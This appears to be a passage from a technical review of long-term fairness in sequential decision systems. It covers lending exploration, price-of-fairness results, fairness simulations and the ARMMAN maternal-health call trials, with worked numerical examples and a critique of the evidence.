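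*Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) also uses rejected people's data, since the lender knows their features even if it doesn't know their outcomes. But the method still requires random decisions and a correction for selection when learning from the outcomes the lender does see.

### Groups the lender knows less about

A lender that has made few loans to a group has less certain predictions about its members. Lee, Padh and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions*, argue that applicants should not be penalised for this uncertainty, especially if it comes from past exclusion. They identify six sources of uncertainty:

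- which existing inequalities the decision-maker should correct
- whether the data represent the population
- whether the recorded features measure what they should
- whether the model is right
- how certain each prediction is
- what would have happened after a different decision.

Suppose a bank requires a 70 percent chance of repayment and estimates a 65 percent chance for each of two applicants. The margin of error is 2 points for the first and 10 points for the second, who belongs to a group with few past borrowers. An ordinary cut-off rejects both. A rule that accounts for uncertainty may approve the second, whose chance could be as high as 75 percent.

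Lee and colleagues compared this rule with a lender that doesn't explore and with three other approaches. One accepts borderline applicants at random, and another favours those more likely to repay. The third, counterfactual utility, trains the model to count the estimated results of loans it didn't make. All five started with a quarter in which every outcome was known, which real lenders seldom have.

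In the main experiment, the exploration rules performed much like the lender that didn't explore. Counterfactual utility reduced group differences the most when the records understated one group's repayment, and the paper's main text reports little or no loss of profit overall. But in the wider tests in its appendix, counterfactual utility was consistently the least profitable method, and it was the least fair when one group's income was recorded wrongly. Exploration that favoured likely repayers was the most profitable in nearly every condition.

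The formula for counterfactual utility also changes within the paper. In the definition, rejecting someone who would repay is a loss, but in the printed training objective it is a gain. If the experiments used the printed objective, their results are not evidence that counting missed opportunities makes lending fairer.

### Is it right to accept people at random?

Exploration can harm the people who are accepted through it. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 loans that a German lender granted without scoring the applicants. These loans defaulted at 1.7 times the rate of the lender's normally accepted loans. *On Consequentialism and Fairness* (2020) warns that lending to people who can't afford the loans could have severe consequences for them. Medicine requires randomised trials, but the paper points out that doctors broadly agree on the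 goal, findings usually apply to other patients, and established safeguards protect participants. According to the paper, these conditions probably don't hold in most social policy.

*Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (2021) raises the related objection that testing treatments with unknown effects can place undue risk on one person for the benefit of others. It accepts that the benefits may sometimes outweigh the harms.

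A policy can explore without randomising every decision. Kilbertus and colleagues consider releasing defendants by coin flip unethical, and show that a policy can learn as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of acceptance. Their semi-logistic policy accepts everyone the model expects to be worth accepting and randomises only among the rest. In lending, this means that no one the model would accept is refused by chance, but some people get a loan they may be unable to repay. A lender could also accept every nth applicant by a fixed rule.

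The harm depends on who receives the extra loans. In Liu and colleagues' model, some loans that lose the bank money still raise borrowers' scores on average, while riskier ones lower them. SELLF's lending simulation makes exploration look safer, because a default lowers a score by only as much as a repayment raises it. A lender explores when it is unsure how risky a loan is, so it may not know beforehand whether the loan is likely to help or harm the borrower.

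Exploration also raises legal problems. Lee and colleagues note that it may lead to different decisions for two similar applicants, which could breach European non-discrimination law in some cases. An applicant may also find a lottery unfair even if it improves later decisions for the group. Lee and colleagues reply that avoiding exploration also has a downside, because the lender may keep rejecting people who would repay. They suggest exploring only in uncertain cases and basing the amount of exploration on the lender's tolerance for risk, but they leave open whether such policies would be lawful.

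The benefits may also come too late for the people who take the risk. Lee and colleagues point out that in one experiment by Kilbertus and colleagues, random policies did not overtake fixed cut-offs until the 50th round. A borrower who defaults on an exploratory loan in the first round has a worse credit record long before then. The lender could leave such defaults off the borrower's record, but borrowers who knew this might repay less often, which would make the data a poor guide to repayment of ordinary loans.

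## Does long-run fairness cost the decision-maker?

On past data, fairness usually costs the decision-maker something, and a trade-off curve shows how much for a whole range of policies. To draw one, an analyst picks a fairness weight λ between 0 and 1 and finds the policy that minimises

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness.

With λ = 0 the policy ignores fairness, and with λ = 1 it ignores profit. Finding a policy for each of many values of λ gives a set of Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy improves on one of them in profit or fairness without doing worse on the other. The lender and its applicants can then discuss which of these policies to choose.

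The curve compares all policies on the same applicants, even though each policy would change the population it is later applied to. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi and colleagues take policies that are Pareto-optimal on old data, let each one change the population for one round, and score it again on the resulting population. One policy post-deployment dominates another if, on this second scoring, it is at least as good on both profit and fairness and better on at least one of them.

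### A ranking that reverses after one round

Suppose a lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so it breaks even on applicants with an 80 percent chance of repaying. High scorers have a 90 percent chance of repaying, middle scorers 78 percent and low scorers 50 percent. A repayment moves a middle scorer up to the high level, any default moves the borrower to the low level, and a refusal changes nothing. Group A has 20 high scorers, 50 middle scorers and 30 low scorers. Group B has 80 high scorers and 20 low scorers. A strict policy lends only to high scorers, and a fairer policy lends to middle scorers too.

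| | Strict policy | Fairer policy |
|---|---|---|
| Profit from A, round one | 10 | 5 |
| Profit from A, round two | 9 | 28.5 |
| A's acceptance rate, rounds one and two | 20%, 18% | 70%, 57% |
| B's acceptance rate, rounds one and two | 80%, 72% | 80%, 72% |

In round one, the fairer policy loses an average of 0.1 per middle scorer. But 39 of the 50 repay and become high scorers, who each bring in 0.5 in round two. The fairer policy therefore earns more after deployment, although the strict one looked more profitable on the old data. The other 11 middle scorers default and end up worse off than if the lender had refused them.

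Valdrighi and colleagues' general condition concerns an applicant exactly at the break-even point, on whom a loan costs the lender nothing on average today. If the applicant repays, the chance of repaying next time rises from the break-even level c to some higher level p⁺, so the next loan is profitable. An applicant who defaults or whom the lender refuses gets no loan next time and brings in nothing. If a default costs the lender L, accepting this applicant improves its next-round result by

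L × (p⁺ − c).

With L = 4, c = 0.8 and p⁺ = 0.9, the gain is 0.4, so a lender that counts only the results of loans it makes gains in the next round by lending slightly more to the disadvantaged group, provided that repaying a loan makes people more likely to repay again. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that some larger fairness weight then dominates every sufficiently small one, but this doesn't mean that the fairest possible policy benefits the lender.

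The definition of dominance also leaves out first-round profit. If repaying in round one raised a middle scorer's chance of repaying in round two to only 0.82, the fairer policy would earn 5 less in round one and 3.9 more in round two. It would still dominate, but the lender would earn less overall.

### Helping the worst-off group or equalising the groups

The result depends on how the curve's formula defines "unfairness". Rawlsian (max-min) fairness depends only on the worst-off group, for example on the rejection rate in group A. Giving it more weight never lowers any group's acceptance rate. Egalitarian fairness depends on the gap between groups, which a lender can also narrow by rejecting more people in group B.

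In the example, the fairer policy leaves a gap of 10 points in round one. The lender could close it by accepting ten of A's low scorers, at a cost of 1.5 each, or by refusing ten of B's high scorers, at a cost of 0.5 each. An egalitarian lender would choose the refusals because they are cheaper, though they help nobody. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore add two conditions for egalitarian fairness. The lender's gain on the disadvantaged group must outweigh its loss on the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other.

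The researchers tested both kinds of fairness on the American credit scores that Liu and colleagues used, with 500,000 simulated applicants, 12 percent of them Black and the rest white. The lender gained 1 from a repayment and lost 5 on a default. Repaying added 75 points to a score, defaulting took off 150, and a refusal took off 50. With Rawlsian fairness, the cut-off for white applicants stayed near 600, and the lender's next-round results improved as the weight on fairness rose from 0 to about 0.2. With egalitarian fairness, the cut-off for white applicants rose to 700 at a weight of about 0.4. Losses from lending less to this much larger group outweighed the gains, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

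Valdrighi and colleagues also varied how many points a repayment adds, using Rawlsian fairness. With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655.

| Points for repaying | Weights below this are dominated | Cut-off for Black applicants at this weight |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 | 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 | 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 | 0.27 | 550 |

The case for fairness is stronger, for borrowers as well as the lender, when a repayment adds more points to the borrower's score. If repaying adds 37.5 points, a loan raises the score on average only when the chance of repayment is above 80 percent. The lender breaks even at 83 percent, so few of the extra loans help the people who receive them. If repaying adds 150 points, a loan raises the score on average whenever the chance of repayment is above 50 percent. The point changes are again assumptions, and the policies use a separate cut-off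 for each group, which may be illegal in lending.

### When the lender gains because borrowers get worse

A lender might instead judge its policy by accuracy, which counts as errors both loans that default and refusals of people who would have repaid. Valdrighi and colleagues warn that accuracy can improve because people become less qualified.

Suppose an applicant has a 50 percent chance of repaying. If the lender refuses, that chance stays the same, and the lender's next decision has a 50 percent chance of being wrong whether it lends or refuses. If it lends and the applicant defaults, the chance of repaying falls to, say, 10 percent, and next time the lender can refuse with only a 10 percent chance of error. If the applicant repays, the chance stays at 50 percent. Lending therefore reduces both the lender's expected error next time and the applicant's average chance of repaying from 50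 to 30 percent.

The researchers found this effect in the credit data when they assumed that defaults lower scores and nothing raises them. As the fairness weight rose from zero, accuracy improved while Black applicants' average chance of repaying fell. A lender that counted only the results of its loans saw no improvement in accuracy. If a refusal harms people more than a default does, equality of opportunity, like the benefit rate, can seem to improve because refused people stop being qualified.

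### The price of fairness in one round and in many

Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, ask how much profit a fairness rule can cost at worst. Their price of fairness is

1 − (best profit under the rule) / (best profit without it),

for the least favourable population. The rule requires the groups' mean scores to be within α points of each other after the decisions. For a single round, they prove that the price approaches 100 percent as α approaches zero.

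A simplified version of their example shows why. Everyone in B will repay, and each person in A has an even chance of repaying. The lender gains 1 from a repayment and loses 1 on a default, so it earns nothing on average from A. Repaying adds 50 points to a person's score, and defaulting subtracts 50. B's mean score starts 1 point above A's, and the gap may not exceed 5 points. Lending to A leaves A's mean unchanged on average, so lending to a share s of B widens the gap to 1 + 50s. The lender can therefore accept at most 8 percent of B, which reduces its profit by 92 percent without benefiting A.

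A single point would not realistically separate an even chance from certainty, but the decision-maker would lose just as much if the groups started 100 points apart and the limit were 104. The loss comes from holding B back, as it does under egalitarian fairness.

Jabbari and Wang also prove that the price can be high when the two groups are nearly identical, if the lender never makes loans that both lose money and lower scores on average. The limit must be very strict for this to happen. Suppose 98 percent of each group have the same very low scores and never get loans, and the other 2 percent are as in the example. Lending to all of B's 2 percent would raise B's mean by only 1 point, so a 5-point limit would cost the lender nothing. The price reaches 92 percent only if the limit is a tenth of a point. Jabbari and Wang give conditions under which the one-round price is lower, but even their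 best guarantee allows a price of 87.5 percent.

Over many rounds, the lender can invest in people whose loans lose money at first but raise their scores on average. In Liu and colleagues' model, these are applicants with a repayment probability between 2/3 and 0.8. Jabbari and Wang's policy keeps lending to these people and to profitable borrowers in both groups. Under their assumptions, nearly all these borrowers eventually reach the top score, where they always repay. The early losses then stop while the profits continue, so the price of fairness falls to zero or nearly zero as the number of rounds grows.

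The share of profit a lender loses to a fairness rule depends on how long it lends and how much it values later profits. Suppose it could earn 50 per round without the rule, but with the rule earns 30 for the first 20 rounds and 50 after that. It loses 40 percent of its profit over 20 rounds, 8 percent over 100 and 0.8 percent over 1,000. These figures count profits in every round equally, as Jabbari and Wang do. With a discount factor of 0.9, the loss would never fall below about 35 percent, because the first 20 rounds account for most of the discounted total.

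The assumptions are also demanding. In one version of the theorem, if B's eligible members give it an advantage of 20 points on a 100-point scale, the risk of default among everyone who gets a loan has to be a small fraction of 20 percent. If the risk is at most 2 percent, a loan loses money on average only if a default costs more than 49 times what a repayment earns, so few lenders would have any loss-making applicants to invest in. The other version allows higher risks, but the lender has to make many loans to each person before updating their score. In both versions, people who are too risky for a loan never get one, so the limit has to allow for the gap they leave.

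In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, the investment policy earned more than a short-sighted policy and two policies that limited the gap in every round. The paper's listed baseline payoffs make this result hard to interpret. With those payoffs, the lender breaks even when a borrower has a 50 percent chance of repaying, but a loan raises the borrower's score on average only if that chance is above 87.5 percent. A short-sighted lender would therefore make many profitable loans that lower people's scores, which the theory assumes can't happen. No loss-making loan would raise scores on average. If the simulation used these payoffs, the investment policy earned more by withholding harmful loans, and few people in the disadvantaged group, whose average chance of repaying was about 70 percent, would have received loans.

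### When helping the worst-off raises average welfare

A public programme can count the benefit to recipients as its own return. *Policy Design in Long-Run Welfare Dynamics* (Wu, Abebe and colleagues, 2025) studies a programme that can help only a few people at a time, while everyone else's welfare tends to decline. A utilitarian policy helps whoever would benefit most now, and a Rawlsian policy helps whoever has the least. In this setting, better-off people gain more from help and lose less without it.

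Suppose the programme can help one person in ten each round. Help adds 30 units of welfare to someone at the bottom and 40 to someone at the top. A person who goes without help loses 3 units at the bottom and 1 at the top. The utilitarian policy ends up always helping the same well-off person, who gains 40 each round, while the other nine sink to the bottom and lose 3 each, for a total gain of 13. Under the Rawlsian policy, everyone eventually reaches the top level. Each round, one person then gains 40 and the other nine lose 1 each, for a total gain of 31.

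The Rawlsian policy does better because help is strong enough to lift everyone. Even when all ten people are at the bottom, the person helped gains 30, while the other nine lose a total of 27. Wu and colleagues call this the survival condition. If help added only 5 at the bottom and 8 at the top, no policy could stop the group's decline. The Rawlsian policy would leave everyone at the bottom, and the group would lose 22 per round, compared with 19 under the utilitarian policy. Wu and colleagues prove that under such a "ruin condition", the utilitarian policy does at least as well as the Rawlsian one.

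They also prove that, when survival is possible, choosing people at random does as well in the long run as the Rawlsian policy. The advantage therefore comes from not abandoning anyone, so the programme doesn't need to find the worst-off person each time. If everyone declines at the same rate, the utilitarian and Rawlsian policies do equally well.

In a simulation that started from American household incomes, the Rawlsian policy did worse than the utilitarian one at first but overtook it after a few hundred steps. The programme helped one of 206 simulated people per step, so by then it could have helped everyone once or twice. An evaluation that ended earlier would have favoured the utilitarian policy. The starting incomes were real, but the researchers chose the effects of help and neglect.

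### Fairness measures that stop conflicting

A decision-maker can also lose more by being fair when it has to satisfy several measures that conflict. Suppose a firm hires 90 percent of qualified applicants and 10 percent of unqualified ones from each of two groups. If 50 of 100 applicants in group A and 80 of 100 in group B are qualified, it hires 50 from A and 74 from B. Its error rates are equal across the groups, but its hiring rates differ, so it doesn't meet demographic parity. It also doesn't meet a measure called sufficiency, because 90 percent of the people hired from A are qualified, compared with 97 percent from B. A well-known theorem shows that a policy generally can't satisfy even two of these three measures at once unless it predicts perfectly or the groups are equally qualified.

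Somerstep, Ritov and Sun (2024), in *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning*, point out that a firm can make the groups equally qualified if its hiring rule affects which skills people learn. If 80 people in each group were qualified, the same hiring rates would satisfy all three measures.

Whether this is possible depends on how much the firm can vary its rule. If it hires everyone above a cut-off on a single test, it must use the same cut-off for both groups to equalize their error rates. Somerstep and colleagues prove that this shared cut-off can't close a gap caused by lower starting skills or higher training costs.

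A firm that assesses many skills has more options. It can weight learnable skills differently for each group, which changes what people study. It can then adjust the weights on skills people can't change, to correct its error rates without affecting anyone's training. Somerstep and colleagues prove that suitable weights exist under simplifying assumptions. In a simulated labour market, their algorithm came close to satisfying all the measures on new workers.

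The firm has to know how workers will respond, and the result applies only to the population that eventually emerges as workers retire and new ones enter. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. A firm might have to give up profit for years before the measures no longer conflict.

### When fairness pays for itself

Fairness can pay for a lender if its loans turn unprofitable applicants into profitable ones and those customers stay. In the example with three score levels, the fairer policy gave up 5 in profit in round one and created 39 new high scorers. The lender must keep more than ten of them to come out ahead over two rounds. If the others take their improved credit records to a competitor, the competitor earns the profit from the first lender's investment. Lenders as a whole could then gain from fairer lending even though no single lender has a reason to start.

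Fairness may cause a permanent loss if decisions can't make people better prospects. In the Eutopia simulator, where loans never change a borrower's risk of default, the performative learner with a fixed penalty on the wealth gap kept only 66 percent of its profit. FCPO lost much of its accuracy in tests on past film ratings, where recommending an obscure film could not attract new fans.

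## How well do the results hold outside the models that produced them?

Whether a policy stays fair depends on how people respond to it. Researchers choose those responses in a proof or simulation, while a replay of old records uses people's responses to an earlier policy. Of these methods, only a field trial measures how people respond to the policy being tested.

| Kind of evidence | The people | Their responses | Examples |
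|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Variables in a model | Assumed | Jabbari and Wang on the price of fairness |
| Synthetic simulation | Invented | Assumed | The lending test by Valdrighi and colleagues, with scores from 1 to 10 |
| Simulation seeded with real data | Drawn from real records | Mostly assumed | Liu and colleagues' credit scores |
| Replay of logs | Real | Recorded under an older policy | FCPO on MovieLens |
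| Field trial | Real | Caused by the policy under test | Phone calls to mothers in India |

Most of the evidence on lending, bail and similar decisions comes from theory or simulation, while studies of recommenders rely on logs and simulated users. In their survey, Gohar and colleagues compare 13 sets of methods and name a specific application for only two. Stoecker and colleagues found that few recommender studies test a correction over several rounds or on live users.

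Real data can make a simulation look better supported than it is. Liu and colleagues used real credit scores but assumed how loans would affect them. Rateike and colleagues call their simulations "semi-synthetic" for a similar reason. Some simulations also base people's responses on data. *Context in Public Health for Underserved Communities* (2024) simulates a phone programme run by the Indian charity ARMMAN, using the recorded characteristics of 24,011 women and the charity's estimates of how engagement changes at each level of risk.

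Studies described as "real-world" may also rely on simulations or past data. The section on real-world uses in Gajane and colleagues' survey includes a simulated vaccination programme and a hiring study based on 88,666 past job applications. The hiring algorithm selected applicants for interview from these records, giving a bonus to those it was unsure about, but it never decided who was actually interviewed. It more than doubled the share of Black and Hispanic applicants among those selected, who were also more likely to be hired. However, the records don't show whether applicants the firm had turned down would have been hired, or how later applicants would have reacted to the new policy.

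### Three problems over many steps

In *Fairness Is Not Static*, D'Amour, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) ran many-step simulations of three problems from earlier research: lending, college admissions and the allocation of attention. They also released their software, ML-fairness-gym, in which a decision-maker's actions change the simulated population it faces next.

In the lending simulation, repayments raise a group's average credit score and defaults lower it. Srinivasan (2020), in *ML-fairness-gym*, compares a bank that maximises profit with one that also enforces equality of opportunity, which means accepting equal shares of qualified applicants from each group. The second bank sometimes used a lower cut-off for the group with lower scores. That group received many more loans than it did from the first bank, but its scores fell further behind. Which bank looks better therefore depends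 on whether a study counts loans or compares credit scores. The second bank also met its target at each step but missed it over the whole run, another case of Simpson's paradox.

In Liu and colleagues' one-step test on American credit scores, equality of opportunity did not lower the Black group's mean score. The extra steps may not be the only reason for the different result. In the software's lending demonstration, a default costs the bank as much as a repayment earns, so the bank gains from lending to anyone with a better than even chance of repaying. In Liu and colleagues' test, a default cost the bank four or ten times what a repayment earned. Under the score changes in their test, a loan to someone with a 60 percent chance of repaying lowers that person's score on average, and only the bank in the demonstration would profit from making it.

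In the admissions simulation, applicants know the college's rule and can pay to raise their scores, for example by taking a preparation course. A college that knows what this costs can set a higher cut-off and select almost as accurately as if nobody had paid. The higher cut-off disadvantages qualified applicants who can't afford to raise their scores. D'Amour and colleagues warn that colleges should consider this problem even if they aren't trying to counter such spending.

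An invented example shows why. Suppose applicants with a natural score of 60 or more are qualified, and natural scores are evenly spread. Members of group B can buy up to 20 points, and members of group A, who have less money, can buy up to 10. Nearly all applicants belong to B, and an unqualified student costs the college three times what a qualified one brings in. The college first sets the cut-off at 60. Members of B with natural scores between 40 and 60 buy just enough points to get in and then do badly, so the college raises the cut-off slightly. This repeats until the cut-off reaches 75. Students admitted with exactly 75 then have natural scores between 55 and 75. Three quarters of them are qualified, so the college breaks even on them and stops raising the cut-off.

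At that point, members of A need a natural score of 65. The college rejects qualified members of A with scores between 60 and 65, and admits unqualified members of B with scores between 55 and 60. In the first round, it rejected no qualified applicants from either group.

The third problem is how to divide limited attention, such as inspections, among sites to discover harmful incidents. Suppose two sites have 6 and 4 incidents a day, and an inspector can visit one of them each day. Based on a one-step analysis, the inspector would choose the first site. But if each visit lowers a site's next daily count by 1 and each day of neglect raises it by 1, an inspector who always visits the first site will find 21 incidents in ten days, while the count at the second climbs to 14. An inspector who visits whichever site has more incidents would find 55 and keep both counts between 4 and 6. This would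 be harder in practice, because the inspector wouldn't know the count at the neglected site.

ML-fairness-gym's documentation, *Environments*, describes these simulations as toy examples and warns that good results in them do not certify a system for real use. The software's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* recommends field tests in addition to simulation. It also rules out leaderboards, because different notions of fairness are hard to compare. Yu et al., Xu et al. and Hu et al. have nonetheless compared algorithms on versions of the same lending, attention and disease tasks.

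Methods ranked differently depending on which team tested them. A-PPO did well in Yu and colleagues' lending test but worse in the other two teams' versions. Both of those teams used a measure that their own method was designed to improve. Wang and colleagues' method no longer showed a benefit for ethnicity when Zhang, Zeng and colleagues analyzed the PowerED records themselves.

### When people respond differently

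Another check is to keep a policy the same and change how people respond to it. *Long-Term Fairness in Sequential Multi-Agent Selection with Positive Reinforcement* (2024) does this for several institutions, such as colleges, that select from the same pool of applicants. In the first version, selecting members of a minority group encourages more of them to apply, and the policy reaches its fairness target. In the second, it is harder for successful applicants to inspire others, and under the same policy the minority may become discouraged and eventually stop applying. The paper suggests that coordination between the institutions could help.

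In *Long term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, simulated people decide whether to keep taking part based on how fair the system seems and what their peers do. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity both reduced the immediate gap in retention between groups. But demographic parity overcorrected, and unfairness accumulated over time. A causal fairness rule kept retention more balanced.

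Two results from earlier sections weakened when the model changed. Rateike and colleagues' bail policy was much less fair with estimated dynamics than with the true ones, and DORL lost its lead over some other recommenders when simulated viewers tolerated more repetition.

Researchers who don't know which assumptions are right can vary many of them at once. *FairSense* (2025) does this for lending, opioid risk scores and predictive policing, and estimates how much each setting affects long-term fairness. In lending, both the bank's payoffs and its decision rule mattered. In policing, discovering more of the incidents outside the supposed hot spots was important. But *FairSense* takes its assumptions from existing studies, and checks its results against earlier analyses, such as Liu and colleagues', rather than what happened to real borrowers. If the earlier models share a mistake, this check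 may not reveal it.

### Choosing which mothers to call

ARMMAN's mMitra programme has tested a policy for repeated decisions on thousands of real people. It sends automated voice messages about health to pregnant women and new mothers in India, about 90 percent of whom live below the international poverty line. Roughly 22 percent drop out within three months. Health workers phone some women to encourage them to keep listening, but there are far too few workers to call everyone.

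*Decisions and Deployment* (Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of work on SAHELI, the system that chooses whom to call. SAHELI treats the choice as a restless bandit, a problem in which a decision-maker can act on only a few of many cases at a time, while all of them keep changing. Each woman has her own MDP with two states, engaged and not engaged. She is engaged in a given week if she listens to at least one message for more than 30 seconds.

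Calculating the best policy for thousands of women together is impractical, so SAHELI gives each woman a priority score called the Whittle index. If the system received a bonus for every week it did not call a woman, her index would be the smallest bonus that made calling and not calling her equally valuable. The system calls the women with the highest scores.

Suppose a woman is not engaged, and a call would raise her chance of being engaged next week from p to q. Once engaged, she has an 80 percent chance of staying engaged each week, with or without a call. Her index is then

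γ(q − p) / (1 − γ(0.8 − p)).

The top of the fraction is the discounted gain next week, and the bottom accounts for how long that gain lasts. With γ = 0.9, three women might have these scores:

| | Engaged next week without a call | With a call | Whittle index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman 1 | 10% | 40% | 0.73 |
| Woman 2 | 50% | 60% | 0.12 |
| Woman 3 | 2% | 5% | 0.09 |

Woman 3 is the least likely to hear the health messages, but she is last in line for a call because a call would probably not change that.

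In the first trial, Mate and colleagues randomly divided 23,003 women into three groups for seven weeks. The restless bandit chose which women to call in one group, women in another were called in turn, and the third group received no calls. The researchers added up how far engagement fell below its starting level each week. The restless bandit reduced this total by 32 percent compared with no calls (p = 0.044, meaning that a difference this large would be unlikely if the calls had no effect). Calling women in turn reduced it by 5 percent (p = 0.74). Compared with calling in turn, the restless bandit reduced the total by 28 percent, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.098).

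A later trial with 9,000 women compared two ways of training the system. The two-stage method first learns to predict each woman's responses as accurately as possible, then calculates the indexes from those predictions. Decision-focused learning trains the model to make predictions that lead to good choices of whom to call, even if the predictions are less accurate. For six weeks, each method chose 300 women a week to call from its own group of 3,000. The group without calls lost a total of 1,765 weeks of engagement. The decision-focused group lost 560 fewer weeks, a reduction of about 31 percent, and the two-stage group lost 181 fewer, or 10 percent. The first trial had also used the two-stage method, so its benefit varied considerably between trials.

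*Preliminary Study of the Impact of AI-Based Interventions* (2024) notes that earlier evaluations had measured only whether women listened. *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues, 2025) therefore studied health behaviour in a trial of 34,453 women, with about 12,000 calls planned. In a survey after the birth, 30.6 percent of women in the calling group were taking calcium, compared with 24.4 percent in the control group (p = 0.041). For iron, the figures were 28.3 and 23.4 percent (p = 0.098). The calling group also scored higher on a question about the baby's birth weight (p = 0.008).

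These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Dasgupta and colleagues report results for 22 questions, three of which had p-values below 0.1. We would expect about two such p-values even if the calls had no effect. The results also leave out the last of the trial's three cohorts, in which the researchers found no significant effect on the answers. They attribute the lack of a significant effect to that cohort's already high rate of listening.

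The birth-weight question may not measure knowledge. An answer counted as correct only if the baby weighed at least 2.5 kilograms, and 99 percent of mothers in both groups already said they knew the weight. A higher score could therefore mean heavier babies rather than better-informed mothers.

The comparison also loses some of the benefit of random assignment, because the calling group included only women who had answered the health worker's call, about 77 percent of those selected, while the control group included everyone the system would have selected, whether or not they would have answered. Dasgupta and colleagues matched women with similar Whittle indexes, but this may not fully account for differences in willingness to answer. The study also compared calls with no calls, so it does not show whether SAHELI's choice of women improved their health more than another way of choosing would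 have.

### Who was left without a call?

Neither Verma and colleagues nor Dasgupta and colleagues report results by social group. The trials balanced characteristics between the groups they compared, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show which women in each group received calls. Calling women in turn gives them more equal access, but its weak result in the first trial suggests that equal access may mean considerably less engagement.

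*IRL for Restless Multi-Armed Bandits with Applications in Maternal and Child Health* (2024) used the charity ARMMAN's records from 2021 to simulate a system whose rewards people had set by hand. The results suggest that the distribution of calls can be very unequal. Of 597 women at high risk, which ARMMAN measures by low education, low income and not owning a phone, 388 had no chance of ever receiving a call. The paper proposes learning the rewards from the pattern of calls that experts want, and having a manager approve them before the system uses them.

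Learning from past calls can preserve such a gap. *Decision-Focused Evaluation* (2023) explains that the model for a January 2022 study learned from the April 2021 study, and a May 2022 model from the January one. If a system seldom calls a certain kind of woman, the next model has little evidence of how she would respond. The lender has a similar problem with rejected applicants, but the programme can still observe whether women it doesn't call listen to the messages.

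One fairness variant of the restless bandit guarantees each person a minimum long-run share of service. With ARMMAN's resources, that minimum would have to be very small. The May 2022 study had 175 calls a week for 15,000 women, so calling everyone once would have taken 86 weeks, and women can stay in the programme only from pregnancy until a year after the birth. Dasgupta and colleagues report that the deployed system calls each woman at most once, because ARMMAN discourages repeated calls to women whose listening doesn't change. Under that rule, a minimum long-run share means little. A more useful guarantee would cover each group's chance of getting a call and how early the call comes.

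### Testing recommenders on a live service

The tests of FairCo, FCPO, DORL and LHRL used logs or simulated users, so they could not show what happened to the people who make the items. Gohar and colleagues' review of fairness in recommender systems describes no live trial, although services may run tests that they do not publish. The review includes a study of male and female musicians in which researchers simulated repeated recommendations and moved male artists down the rankings, with little loss of performance. But a simulation can't show whether women would earn more or release more music as a result.

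An ordinary live test would have trouble answering that question too. Services usually assign users at random to different versions of a recommender, but the same musician appears in each. If a fairer version doubles her plays among half the listeners, her total rises by 50 percent, and the test can't separate the two versions' effects on her career.

The service could instead choose musicians at random for extra exposure, but this would take plays away from the others. Suppose ten musicians each get 100 plays, and the service raises five of them to 120. If the total stays the same, the other five fall to 80. The two groups then differ by 40 plays, twice what the promoted musicians gained. Testing different versions in separate regions would reduce this problem, as long as each musician depends mainly on listeners in one region.

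### What a convincing trial would record

None of the Indian trials or recommender tests checked a long-run fairness guarantee on real people. Lending may be a good place to start, because lenders already have experience with fairness programmes. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, study how the longest-running ones work in practice. A trial of a long-term lending policy would need to record:

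- the fairness measure, its limit and the date for meeting it, all set before the trial starts
- the model's forecasts for each group at several dates
- the group and credit score of every applicant, including those who are refused and those who later stop applying
- repayment by a small random sample of people near the cut-off whom the policy would normally refuse, if such loans are lawful and safeguards limit the harm
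- changes in scores, debts and income, including those caused by other lenders
- the lender's profit, and any changes to the policy during the trial.

The forecasts matter because few trials could run until a population settles. In the slow population described earlier, the model predicts that the gap between groups will shrink from 30 points to 22 over ten rounds. If the gap were still 28 points by then, the lender would know the model was wrong without waiting for the final result.

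A trial of fairness also needs more people than a trial of average benefit. A trial with two equal arms needs about 3,100 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point change in an acceptance rate near 50 percent. For the same chance of detecting a 5-point change in the gap in acceptance rates between two groups, it needs about 12,500 people if the groups are equal in size, and about 21,000 if one group makes up 18 percent of the population, as in Liu and colleagues' credit data.
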